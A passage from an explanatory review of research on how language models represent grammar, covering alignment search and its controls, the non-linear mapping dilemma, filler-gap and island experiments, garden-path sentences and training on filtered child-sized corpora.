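*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) used this score to compare DAS with other ways of finding a direction. Arora and colleagues adapted their sentences from SyntaxGym, whose test suites compare grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. CausalGym instead needs two grammatical beginnings that require different next words, such as the pair about the author and the senators. Arora and colleagues turned the suites into templates and mixed words from different items to generate many more pairs. CausalGym has 29 tasks, 28 of them from SyntaxGym.

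The study tested nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, whose average accuracy on the tasks rose from 62% to 89% with size. Seven methods each supplied a direction for every layer and part of the sentence, and each direction was used in the same replacement formula. Methods that need training used 400 examples per task, and the test used 100 others. The overall score takes the highest score for any part of the sentence in each layer and averages these over layers, because information from the input has to pass through every layer to affect the output.

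DAS has an advantage here because it is the only method that trains on the model's output. To measure this advantage, Arora and colleagues adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks by replacing the expected words with arbitrary ones, so that a swap had to produce "dog" instead of "he" and "give" instead of "she". Selectivity is again the real score minus the control score. The table gives both for the model with one billion parameters.

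| Method | How it finds the direction | Score | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | Trains on the output after the swap | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | Trains a classifier to separate the two types of input | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts the average vector of one type from that of the other | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| k-means | Subtracts the averages of two clusters found without labels | 2.13 | 1.85 |
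| Principal component analysis | Takes the direction in which the vectors vary most | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Adjusts the difference in means for variation within each type | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Random direction | Uses no data | 0.03 | 0.04 |

DAS had by far the highest score in every model, but subtracting the control score removed most of its lead. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the probe was more selective than DAS. Tuning may explain part of the probe's lead, because Arora and colleagues trained two probes for these larger models and reported the better one. Even so, DAS can evidently make a model produce words unrelated to the grammar of the sentence. A large effect from DAS alone is therefore weak evidence that the model normally uses the direction DAS finds.

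The probe's result is also encouraging because its directions changed the model's predictions even though it was trained only to predict labels. Xun's steering experiments, in which probe directions had almost no effect, therefore do not show that such directions are useless in general.

#### How the mechanisms develop during training

Arora and colleagues then applied DAS to checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter model. In one task, "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" should be followed by "any", and the same sentence with "The" in place of "No" should be followed by "some". In the finished model, the information about "No" moves to "that" in the early layers, then to "has" in the middle layers, and in the later layers to "landed", the position where the model predicts the next word.

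The model learned these steps one after another. At training step 1,000, swaps had an effect only at the first word and at "landed". By step 2,000, the word "has" also mattered in the middle layers, and by step 3,000 the word "that" did too. A task with a filler and a distant gap showed a similar sequence, though the main verb became part of the mechanism only after step 10,000. In both tasks, the model first moved information straight from the changed word to the end of the sentence, and later passed it through words in between.

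Arora and colleagues conclude that models learn these mechanisms in distinct stages. The evidence is stronger for the order of the stages than for sudden changes between them, since a gradual change between two saved copies of a model would also look like a jump. DAS also showed some effect in the copy saved before training, when there was no mechanism to find. But probing and DAS gave largely the same results for which words mattered in each layer, so the sequence is probably not an artefact of DAS.

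### Matching any network to any algorithm

Single directions and rotations are very restricted mappings, but the definition of causal abstraction requires neither. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if researchers can use any reversible mapping, they can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it, so the definition doesn't rule out any of those algorithms. The proof assumes that the inputs can be listed, that every layer keeps all the information about the input, that every possible output can be produced by some vector in each layer, and that the network has enough neurons, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.

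In the digits example, if each of the 1,000 inputs produces a different vector at some layer, a mapping can work like a lookup table that assigns the value of x + y to each vector. It can do this even if the network never adds x and y separately. For each swap, the table also needs to list a vector that makes the network output the right total, and by assumption one exists. The researcher then attributes to the network an addition that is actually done by the table.

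Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such mappings can be learned in practice, by replacing the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network. On the task with pairs of objects, accuracy with a rotation fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original study. With the more powerful mapping it was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the mapping. Accuracy was above 80% even in an untrained network.

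Their second task used prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The hypothesised variable was whether the two names reappear in the same order or in reverse. Only the two larger of the four Pythia models they tested learned the task, but the powerful mapping gave perfect accuracy for untrained models of all four sizes. The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, so the results for untrained models show that the problem is broader than the theorem proves.

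The dilemma in the title is that a rotation may miss variables that a network stores in a more complicated form, while a mapping powerful enough to find them may also appear to find variables the network doesn't store. Researchers faced the same choice with probes.

### Restricting the mapping

One reply is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. In the largest of the Pythia models, with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of a linear mapping roughly followed the model's own accuracy on the names task during training, while the most powerful mapping was nearly perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but they can't justify that formally. They recommend a linear mapping to researchers who already have reason to think the variable is stored linearly.

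There is some evidence against the assumption of linearity. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store them in a form that no linear mapping can separate. Geiger, Harding and Icard write in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that they know of no causal variable that pretrained large language models represent non-linearly. But most studies of these models search only with linear mappings, so they would not have found one.

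Linear mappings can also produce false matches. In its inventors' tests on untrained networks, DAS had chance accuracy when the networks were small, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. A wide layer contains so many random directions that some happen to affect the output in the required way. Linear mappings therefore need control tasks and comparisons with untrained networks too.

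*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) instead takes an abstraction as given and examines which changes of representation preserve it. Researchers could use this to judge how far they can safely alter a mapping, but not whether the original mapping was right.

### Requiring the mapping to generalise

Another reply is to test the mapping on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained the powerful mapping on one set of names in the names task and tested it on a different set, its accuracy was low. It had apparently learned facts about particular names. The earlier tests had also used held-out examples, but with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test is not strict enough.

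Geiger, Harding and Icard make generalisation part of their account of explanation. They compare the theorem to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, if computation is defined loosely enough, almost any physical object carries out any computation. They accept this conclusion for networks, holding that a network implements an algorithm if some mapping, however strange, lets a researcher control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour.

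Their reason is that people usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, as well as explain the behaviour they have already observed. Suppose a child sees two shapes and two faces, and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. If the explanation is that the child compares the items within each pair and then compares the results, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. An algorithm mapped to the child's brain by a lookup table that lists only shapes and faces would give no prediction for arrows.

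On this account, the most accurate causal model isn't always the best explanation. Suppose a network treats one mismatched pair as a match and gives a wrong answer. A causal model with a special exception for that pair would fit the network perfectly. A model without the exception fits slightly less well, but it is simpler and lets a researcher say that the network misrepresented the pair. Geiger and colleagues think a network can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it.

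They also cite evidence that variables found with linear mappings help predict how a model will handle variants of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency. This evidence supports their standard, but it does not establish in advance how different the new cases must be. They expect the right restriction on mappings to vary with the system and the task.

By this standard, CausalGym's test is fairly weak, because its training and test sentences come from the same templates. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) uses a harder test, in which a direction learned from one grammatical construction has to work in another.

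## Experiments on grammar that combine sentence design with interventions

Boguraev and colleagues chose seven constructions that link a filler to a gap. Most theories of grammar give these constructions a largely shared analysis, so the researchers hypothesized that a language model also handles them with a shared mechanism. In the table, the sentence beginnings in the second column contain a filler, and those in the third do not. The counts come from 16,622 sentences of web text. The row for embedded questions covers two of the seven constructions, because the study treated questions after "know" and questions after "wonder" as separate constructions.

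| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | The boy and the man liked | 504 |
| Embedded question | I know who the man liked | I know that the man liked | 308 |
| Direct question | Who did the man like | Did the man like | 82 |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | It was clear that the man liked | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | That the man liked | 6 |
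| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked | Actually, the man liked | 6 |

The researchers studied three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used DAS to find a direction that controls whether the model expects a gap, for every layer and each word from the filler to the verb. Copying the activation along this direction from "I know who the man liked" into "I know that the man liked" should make a full stop more likely and "him" less likely. They then applied the direction to a construction that wasn't used to train it, such as the cleft, and calculated the log-odds score.

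Two controls test whether a high score could have another explanation. The first is subject–verb agreement, which also links two separated words but involves no gap. The second uses pairs such as "some man ran" and "that boy liked", which call for a full stop and "him" respectively, although neither contains a filler. A direction that only promoted full stops would work as well on these pairs as on clefts. In single-clause sentences, directions scored significantly higher on filler-gap constructions outside their training set than on either control, at every word tested. The models therefore use at least part of the same mechanism across filler-gap constructions.

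Animacy had a surprisingly large effect, given that the usual account of these constructions gives it no role. Half the sentences were about people and used "who" and "him", and half were about things and used "what" and "it". At the verb, the average score in the 1.4-billion-parameter model was 9.1. A direction scored about 4.3 points higher when the training and test sentences matched in animacy, but only about 0.5 points higher, which was not significant, when the test construction had been in the training set. Boguraev and colleagues compare the animacy effect to the boost that shared words give to structural priming. Another possible explanation is that the direction partly encodes particular words, since changing the animacy also changes the filler and often the expected object.

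The researchers also measured how much transfer each construction gave to the others and received from them. Rarer constructions tended to receive more, and more common ones gave slightly more. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that pseudo-clefts are too rare for a model to develop a separate mechanism for them, so it relies on the one for questions. Topicalisation and relative clauses don't fit the pattern, since topicalisation is rare but received little transfer, and relative clauses are the most common construction but gave little. The researchers attribute this to grammatical differences between these two constructions and the rest. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and six frequencies are too few to test it.

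Directions found in single-clause sentences also transferred weakly to sentences with two clauses, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". They worked up to "nurse", lost much of their effect at "said", and recovered by "liked". The model reads from left to right, and the two kinds of sentence don't differ until after "nurse", so the early success is not evidence of a mechanism that spans clauses. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) applies the same search to models trained on about as much language as a child encounters.

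### Islands in coordinated phrases

Islands, which are positions where a gap is ungrammatical, are a harder test. In 1967 the linguist John Ross proposed that a gap may not appear in only one half of a phrase joined by "and". This rule explains why "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong. But most people accept "I know what she looked down and saw", which breaks the same rule.

*Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) combined human ratings, surprisal and interventions to study this contrast. The ratings came from an earlier study by Abigail Fergus and colleagues, in which 442 people rated 46 such phrases from 1 to 7, with about twenty judgements per phrase. Boguraev and Mahowald could turn 33 of the phrases into minimal pairs. They generated 400 pairs for each phrase and calculated the licensing interaction in 25 models from five families, with 70 million to 9 billion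 parameters. The table shows six of the phrases and the three models that the researchers later examined internally.

| Phrase after "I know what she" | Human rating | GPT-2 | Pythia, 410 million | Qwen2, 0.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| looked down and saw | 6.29 | 6.75 | 5.68 | 4.90 |
| woke up and smelled | 6.16 | 5.76 | 5.85 | 7.13 |
| drove to the market and bought | 5.24 | 4.29 | 3.13 | 4.66 |
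| cooked dinner and read | 2.76 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 1.17 |
| baked cookies and won | 2.16 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| picked strawberries and wrote | 1.89 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.59 |

Across the 33 phrases, the correlation between human ratings and the interaction ranged from 0.54 to 0.80, depending on the model, so the models account for 29% to 64% of the variation in the ratings. The comparison is also inexact because people rated direct questions such as "What did she bake cookies and win?", while the models received embedded ones.

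#### The ordinary mechanism, partly blocked

The first intervention tested whether language models process the acceptable phrases with the same mechanism as ordinary questions. Boguraev and Mahowald trained directions only on simple pairs such as "I saw what she got" and "I saw that she got", then applied them to sentences with "and". They did this for the outputs of whole layers, attention heads and feed-forward parts. For each direction, they trained a second one on the same pairs with the expected words exchanged, and subtracted its score from that of the first.

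The directions had a strong effect where the model predicted a gap and a weak one where it did not. Part of this correlation is automatic, because if changing "that" to "what" in the sentence has little effect on the model's prediction of the next word, copying a piece of that change inside the network cannot have much effect either. The directions' success on the acceptable phrases is more informative, because none of the training sentences contained two joined verbs. If the model had a separate mechanism for such phrases, the directions would not have worked on them.

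To study the blocking itself, the researchers trained directions on a different contrast, between eight phrases that people and models both accept and eight that both reject. They swapped activations from sentences such as "I saw what she looked down and saw" into sentences such as "I saw what she baked cookies and won". The swap made the models expect a gap in phrases that normally rule one out, including phrases outside the training set. When the researchers measured where all 33 phrases fell along the direction, those with intermediate acceptability tended to fall between the two extremes, which is evidence that the blocking is a matter of degree.

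Boguraev and Mahowald had expected the effect to appear mainly at the second verb, where it becomes clear whether a gap is possible. In Pythia and Qwen2 the effect was weak until then, but in GPT-2 it was already strong after the first verb. The choice of phrases may explain this early effect. The first verb has no object in any of the eight acceptable phrases ("looked down", "went home") but has one in all eight unacceptable phrases ("baked cookies", "played soccer"). A simple classifier given only standard word vectors for the first verb and its complement sorted all 16 phrases correctly. The direction could therefore represent whether the first verb has an object, a possibility that Boguraev and Mahowald acknowledge they can't rule out.

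#### A hypothesis about "and"

To see what else the direction distinguishes, they ran 100,000 eight-token passages from Project Gutenberg's old books through GPT-2 and recorded where each passage fell along the direction for the word "and" in layer 6. At the end associated with acceptable phrases, "and" mostly joined successive actions, as in "crept up and stolen". At the other end, it joined things, as in "meat and bread" or "books and papers". Other words were divided in the same way, with "to" and "for" at the first end and "or" and "nor" at the second.

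This leads Boguraev and Mahowald to hypothesize that "and" has two representations. In "looked down and saw", it marks a relation between events, much as "to" marks a purpose, and a gap is possible. In "baked cookies and won", it is a purely logical connective, which doesn't allow a gap. Ross had suggested that "went to the store and bought" derives from "went to the store to buy", and the linguist Andrew Kehler later tied such gaps to whether one event follows from or causes another. Boguraev and Mahowald's proposal differs from Ross's in treating the distinction as gradual and as part of the meaning of "and".

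Alternatively, the direction may simply separate contexts where GPT-2 predicts a noun after "and" from those where it predicts a verb. GPT-2 hasn't yet processed the second verb when it reaches "and". After "baked cookies and", the next word could easily be another noun, such as "cakes", while after "looked down and" it is almost certain to be a verb. Such a split would produce the same two lists of passages. Testing phrases that people accept even though the first verb has an object would help to decide between the explanations.

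### Transfer between languages

If different constructions in English share a mechanism, the same construction in different languages might too. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, using four models with about 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, two built to be multilingual and two from the Llama 3.2 family. They covered fifteen languages, but not every language has every construction, so they tested subject-verb agreement in twelve, gender agreement between a name and a pronoun in thirteen, and filler-gap sentences in seven.

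A direction trained on English might change "is" to "are" after "The man near the cabinet". The researchers then used it on the Italian "L'uomo vicino alla tavola" to see whether it changed "è" to "sono". They had two main controls:

- **Random labels.** The sentence stays the same, but the score compares unrelated words like CausalGym's "dog" and "give", which the direction should not affect.
- **Other constructions.** The direction for number is applied to sentences about gender or gaps, where it should have no effect.

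Transfer to other languages was significantly higher than both controls for every construction, model and word position. It was stronger between languages with similar grammar, as measured by a database of syntactic features. Belonging to the same language family had a less consistent effect, and no detectable effect for filler-gap sentences. The number of parameters had no significant effect on overall transfer.

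Languages with similar grammar usually also have related words and shared tokens, and the study can't separate their effects on transfer. This weakens Boguraev and colleagues' argument that the directions encode grammar rather than translations, such as the match between "what" and the Italian "cosa". They argue that translations would not transfer better between similar languages, but translations might do so if those languages have more vocabulary in common. Transfer between languages with different scripts is better evidence, because shared tokens can contribute little there.

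The researchers also looked for the frequency effect from the English study, using the one model with public training data, and found little sign of it. Languages that gave a lot of transfer also received a lot, and these were mostly the languages most similar to the others in the sample. But for gender agreement, the amount of training text predicted a language's role in transfer almost as well as similarity did (a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.85 for similarity). All of these correlations are uncertain because each construction was tested in only 7 to 13 languages.

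### Which heads do the work

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Ryoma Kumon and Hitomi Yanaka raise two objections to the English study. A direction in the residual stream doesn't show which components put the information there, since two constructions could use different attention heads that happen to write similar vectors. A trained direction may also fit the particular words in its training sentences. Kumon and Yanaka used activation patching instead, which involves no training.

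Their sentences covered the same seven filler-gap constructions, with a vocabulary of more than 4,000 words and several possible next words per construction. For comparison, they included eight environments that allow "any" or "ever", such as negation, questions and "if" clauses. As a control, they used sentences about capital cities ("Paris is the capital of"), in which factual knowledge links two words a similar distance apart. They tested three Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters.

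In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the same three attention heads, two in layer 7 and one in layer 9, carried information about the filler to the verb in all seven constructions. The control had a different pattern. Tests on twenty natural sentences with embedded questions identified the same heads. The environments for "any" did not share a set of components in this way. For example, the information moved forward earlier after "no" than in other environments, and the most important components for "if" clauses differed from those for superlatives. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that "any" depends on meaning as well as structure, and that the meanings involved vary.

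Checkpoints saved during training provide separate evidence about the role of frequency. Patching effects for embedded questions had nearly reached their final level by step 4,000, while effects for the much rarer pseudo-clefts were still below their final level at step 10,000. By the end of training, the same attention heads were involved in both constructions. This is consistent with the idea that the model comes to process a rare construction using the mechanism for a common one, but it doesn't show that the mechanism was carried over from one to the other.

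To check whether the three heads matter outside the templates, Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the heads' outputs by factors from 0.8 to 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP. Larger factors mostly raised accuracy on filler-gap sentences or left it unchanged where it was already near the maximum. They also helped with agreement when another noun came between subject and verb, but not with islands or with words like "any". The heads therefore seem to track long-distance structure more generally. Patching could not have revealed this wider role because it used only filler-gap sentences.

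#### Does alignment search fit the vocabulary?

Kumon and Yanaka then trained directions with DAS on six constructions and tested them on the seventh, once with familiar vocabulary and once with entirely new words and a new template. On the new sentences, the DAS scores fell sharply, while the patching results hardly changed. The stable patching results are less impressive than they sound, because patching learns nothing from one set of sentences that could fail on another. The drop in DAS scores is a real problem for the transfer studies and makes the word-based explanation of the animacy effect more likely.

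The multilingual study, published four months later, adds another control in response to this objection. Boguraev and colleagues kept the beginnings of the sentences and replaced the words that should follow, for example "is" and "are" with "has" and "have". For subject–verb agreement, transfer to other languages remained significantly higher than both controls in every comparison. This answers the objection well for agreement, where it was already weaker because most of the languages use different verb forms.

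For filler-gap sentences, the answer is incomplete. Transfer remained well above the scores on other constructions, but it was significantly above the random-label control in only 4 of 12 comparisons. The researchers attribute this to the small number of languages and the way they scaled the scores. Punctuation may also have contributed. In five of the seven languages, the expected word after a gap was originally a full stop, so a direction that promotes full stops would have transferred between them without representing gaps. The two main controls could not detect this because neither involves a full stop. The evidence became much weaker when the new control replaced the full stop with a comma. The new control also left the beginnings of the sentences unchanged, whereas Kumon and Yanaka had changed the whole vocabulary.

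Patching therefore provides stronger evidence than DAS that filler-gap constructions in English share components. These studies include no equivalent patching result for filler-gap mechanisms shared between languages.

### Garden-path sentences and two readings

The constructions so far have one correct analysis, but the fragment "After the politician signed the bill" still allows two. "The bill" can be the object of "signed", in which case a comma can follow, or it can begin a new clause, in which case the next word could be "was". Psycholinguists disagree about whether people follow one reading at a time or several in parallel. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked for both readings inside Pythia-70M and the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

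They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector x as a much longer list of numbers f, called features:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts E, D, b and c so that x̂ comes close to x while most entries of f are zero for any given input. Since few features are active at once, each is often easier to interpret than a single neuron. In Pythia-70M, each autoencoder had 32,768 features.

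Hanna and Mueller needed to know how much each feature affects the preference m, which is the probability of the comma minus the probability of "was". Setting thousands of features to zero one at a time is slow, so they estimated each effect from the feature's activation a and the slope of m:

effect ≈ a × (average slope of m as the feature goes from 0 to a)

The researchers ran this method on 24 sentences like the one about the politician and 24 like "The guitarist knew the song", which can end there or continue with "was too long". The method selected 65 features for the first type and 155 for the second, and the researchers labelled them by hand from the texts that activate them most. In the early layers, most features responded to a single word, such as "the". Later layers had features for subjects, objects and the ends of clauses.

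A causal test supported the labels. Hanna and Mueller set the subject features to a high value and the object features to zero, and adjusted the clause-end features to match. This made "was" more likely than the comma in Pythia's output, reversing the original order. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. The result held on nearly 8,000 further sentences of each type.

But the selected features are far from the whole mechanism. If they accounted for it exactly, running the model with only those features would reproduce the full preference, giving a score of 1. The scores were 3.48 and 0.20 in Pythia and 0.23 and 0.07 in Gemma. The score of 3.48 probably means the list omits many features that favour the object reading.

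On the ambiguous sentences, more than half the features for each reading were active, and Hanna and Mueller conclude that the models represent both readings at once. A probe that predicts grammatical links also gave both readings a moderate probability. But this is weak evidence for two readings, because when a sentence allowed only one, such as "After the politician arrived the bill", the probe still gave the impossible reading some probability in most cases. The features are better evidence because changing them changes the model's prediction. Still, as Hanna and Mueller note, active features for both readings do not necessarily mean that the model treats them as competing alternatives. *Priors in Time* (2025) gives another reason for caution about the method. It reports that autoencoder features were extremely sensitive to the difference between garden-path sentences and their unambiguous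 controls.

#### What remains of the wrong reading

Hanna and Mueller also tested what happens after the ambiguity ends, by asking questions such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" about "The boy fed the chicken smiled". Gemma answered 83% and 71% of the questions correctly for the two types of sentence, but the features behind its answers had almost no overlap with those from the first experiment. They conclude that Gemma doesn't reuse its earlier analysis. The small overlap is limited evidence for this, because the features found in each experiment cover only part of a mechanism.

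Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, found a clear after-effect by combining garden paths with structural priming. The prime is "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", where "the deer" first looks like the object of "hunted". The target begins "While the nurse washed the baby", and Ding measured the log odds that a model treats "the baby" as an object. A missing comma in the prime could affect the target by itself, and so could the verb, so the design crosses the two:

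residue = (hunted − slept, without a comma) − (hunted − slept, with a comma)

Each word stands for the log odds of an object after a prime with that verb. "Slept" can't take an object, so only "hunted" without a comma leads a model to the wrong reading. The residue averaged 0.72 nats across 22 models, which roughly doubles the odds of an object. The residue was 76% as large as the effect of a prime in which "the deer" really is the object.

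Activation patching traced the residue to the vectors for "the deer". A transformer computes these before it reaches "ran" and never revises them, so it can still retrieve the object reading from them when processing later words. Replacing those vectors removed almost all of the residue in the models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. The vectors at and after "ran" had an opposite effect, lowering the model's surprisal at another garden path. The residue isn't purely grammatical in every model. In Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, 45% of it remained when the prime was "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods", where "the deer" can't be the object but the words "hunted the deer" still occur together.

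### What could apply to people

Some of these results depend on the design of transformers. The location of three attention heads in Pythia is not evidence about the brain, and people may well revise their memory of "the deer" in a way that a transformer can't. The finding that models keep two readings active doesn't show that people do.

It also doesn't explain why models predict so much less difficulty with garden-path sentences than people have. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* tests whether people have more difficulty because they keep fewer readings in mind. Limiting the number of readings in models that build explicit sentence structures increased the predicted difficulty, but it remained orders of magnitude too small, even when the researchers removed the correct reading. They suggest that people also need time to reanalyse the sentence. *An Existence Proof for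 Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) argues that surprisal from a suitable model could be enough to explain people's slowdown, though it cites a finding that the usual models predict only about a tenth to a thirtieth of it.

These studies are more useful to theories of human language when they predict something that researchers can measure in people. If "and" has two representations, Boguraev and Mahowald expect priming experiments to show that people process "went out and got" more like "riding up to him" than like "drank whiskey and ate". Based on the multilingual results, Boguraev and colleagues propose testing whether bilingual speakers show stronger priming between the languages that transfer more in models, but neither group has run its experiment.

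Human data on the abandoned reading come from a 2006 study by Roger van Gompel and colleagues. People completed fragments such as "While the nurse washed" with an object 33.6% of the time after reading a garden-path sentence and 29.1% after reading the same sentence with a comma. Ding found that this difference reverses in language models, which also imitate the missing comma and write garden-path sentences of their own. The effect of the abandoned reading appears in the models only when sentences with a verb that takes no object are added as a further control. Running the experiment on people with that control would show how much of the 4.5-point difference comes from the abandoned reading.

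## Training models on controlled text

Interventions on activations show how a trained network produces an output, but not which sentences in its training text made it work that way. Researchers who study how children learn language similarly ask what a learner has to hear before making a given generalisation.

English questions are the usual example. To turn "The man who can read will leave" into a question, speakers move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front: "Will the man who can read leave?" A child who moved the first auxiliary instead would say "Can the man who read will leave?" Most questions that children hear have one auxiliary and fit both rules. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that sentences which distinguish the rules make up less than 0.1% of speech to children. Yet children consistently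 follow the right rule from about age four and a half. Noam Chomsky and other linguists conclude that children are born with a bias towards the right kind of rule. This is known as the poverty of the stimulus argument. Its opponents reply that children get enough indirect evidence from other sentences.

To settle this, someone would have to raise one group of children with the distinguishing sentences and another without them. That would be unethical, and nobody can control everything a child hears for years. With language models, the experiment takes four steps:

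1. Find the target sentences in a corpus with a text pattern or an automatic parser, and check by hand how many the search misses.
2. Remove or rewrite them, then add other text so that both versions of the corpus have the same number of tokens.
3. Train models from scratch on each version with the same settings, and repeat with several random seeds.
4. Compare the models on test sentences that neither version contains.

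The difference in scores estimates the effect of the removed sentences on that kind of model. Training a second model on a copy of the text with the same amount removed at random shows how much of the effect comes from having less text.

### A construction the models never saw

*Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) studies phrases like "a beautiful five days", in which "a" unexpectedly goes with a plural noun. It uses BabyLM, a corpus of about 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by age twelve. The construction appears in 2,448 of the corpus's 11.5 million utterances.

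The test had 2,027 sentences that people had rated as clearly acceptable. A model got an item right if it gave the correct phrase a higher SLOR (the score that adjusts for length and word frequency) than all four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Random guessing would get 6.25% of items right. Models trained on the full corpus scored about 70%, and models trained without the construction scored 47%. Models that only count sequences of two or four words scored 0%.

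In another version of the corpus, Misra and Mahowald changed every example they found to an order that English doesn't allow, as in "five beautiful a days". Models trained on it scored 37% on this order and about 43% on the real construction, which they had not seen. Something else in the corpus must have favoured the real order. A few examples that the search missed are unlikely to be the reason, because scrambling only 300 phrases, a generous estimate of the number missed, hardly changed the scores.

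Misra and Mahowald then removed related phrases as well. Without phrases that treat a quantity as a single thing, such as "a few days is all we need", models gave the unseen construction a probability 36.5% lower on average. Removing random text had less effect, and removing phrases like "the usual forty dollars" had almost none. When the corpus still contained the construction, removing related phrases had much less effect. These comparisons used only the score of the correct phrase. The scores of the corrupted versions may have fallen too, so the result doesn't show directly that the models lost their preference for the right order.

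### Which sentences supply the indirect evidence

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which related constructions might matter. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, searched for them with influence functions, which estimate a training sentence's effect without retraining. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside the direct examples and selected the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained without those sentences.

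Removing the indirect evidence for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for all 15 phenomena and all five starting models. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Accuracy on other phenomena fell by a median of only 0.3 points, so the removed sentences were not just generally useful. But Dai and colleagues chose the sentences and tested the models with minimal pairs from the same templates, so some of the drop may be specific to those templates.

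Other filters have left models with little to generalise from. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. At that size, removing reflexives such as "himself" cut accuracy on them from 75% to 50%, which is chance. Removing words like "anymore" cut accuracy on those from 86% to 54%. These two filters deleted every sentence containing the words, so the models had never seen "himself" or "herself" and had no basis for choosing between them. In Misra and Mahowald's test, the words were familiar and only their arrangement was new. Models can apparently learn from indirect evidence how to arrange words they know, but they still need some experience of the words themselves. Sindlinger and colleagues trained only one model per condition, and at 68 million tokens removing reflexives raised accuracy by 3.6 points, so the exact size of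 the drops is uncertain.

Models trained on a human-sized corpus may learn grammatical form more easily than meaning. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) found that such models generalised to the form of "let alone" but not to its meaning.

### Child-sized corpora

A corpus with as many words as a twelve-year-old has encountered is still too large for questions about young children. Yang and colleagues built corpora of 10, 30 and 50 million words, which cover most estimates of what children hear by the age of five. About three quarters of the text is transcribed speech. One version leaves out direct evidence for the rules under test, and another includes it at its natural rate. The table shows percentage accuracy at 50 million words. Guessing would score 50%, and the transformer scores are averages of three runs.

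| Rule, with a correct example | Transformer without direct evidence | Transformer with direct evidence | 5-gram without direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: "Will the man who did read the book leave?" | 53.8 | 54.1 | 56.9 |
| Reflexives: "The boy said the girl likes herself" | 65.1 | 62.1 | 43.1 |
| Islands: "What did the girl see that he likes?" | 72.2 | 76.2 | 61.4 |
| "Wanna": "When do you wanna laugh?", not "Who do you wanna laugh?" | 84.9 | 75.2 | 74.6 |

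Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn such rules from indirect evidence alone. The result for reflexives supports this best, because the 5-gram model does worse than chance on them. The result for questions is not persuasive, because the 5-gram model does better than the transformer there. The edit also had side effects. The largest difference between the two transformers is on "wanna", although the restored sentences were evidence only about questions and reflexives. Yang and colleagues suggest that removing other questions made those with "wanna" relatively more common.

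Children seem to learn most of these rules from less input, although tests on children and on models differ too much for an exact comparison. Yang and colleagues tried to bring models closer to children with three built-in biases, including a preference for recent words that faded during training. The biases improved results on general tests of grammar but did not consistently help with these rules. Even if a model learned every rule, that would show only that the text contains enough evidence for some learner. Children could still be using an innate bias, or evidence that isn't in the text.

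#### Does a shared mechanism develop?

In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Atrey Desai and Sathvik Nair tested whether a model trained on BabyLM develops the shared filler-gap mechanism that earlier studies found in much larger models. They compared questions like "What did the student read?" with topicalisation ("Actually, the book the author read"), which is almost absent from speech to children. They used distributed alignment search at 19 points in training, from 1 million to 100 million tokens, to find a direction that controls whether the model expects a gap. The table gives the log-odds scores at 100 million tokens for the best layer in each case.

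| Direction trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalisation | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Directions found on one construction also worked on the other, but less well, so the mechanism is only partly shared. They also worked better when the training and test sentences were both about people or both about things, as in the larger models. Transfer was stronger from the rare construction to the common one, the opposite of what Desai and Nair had expected, but results from later in training were inconclusive.

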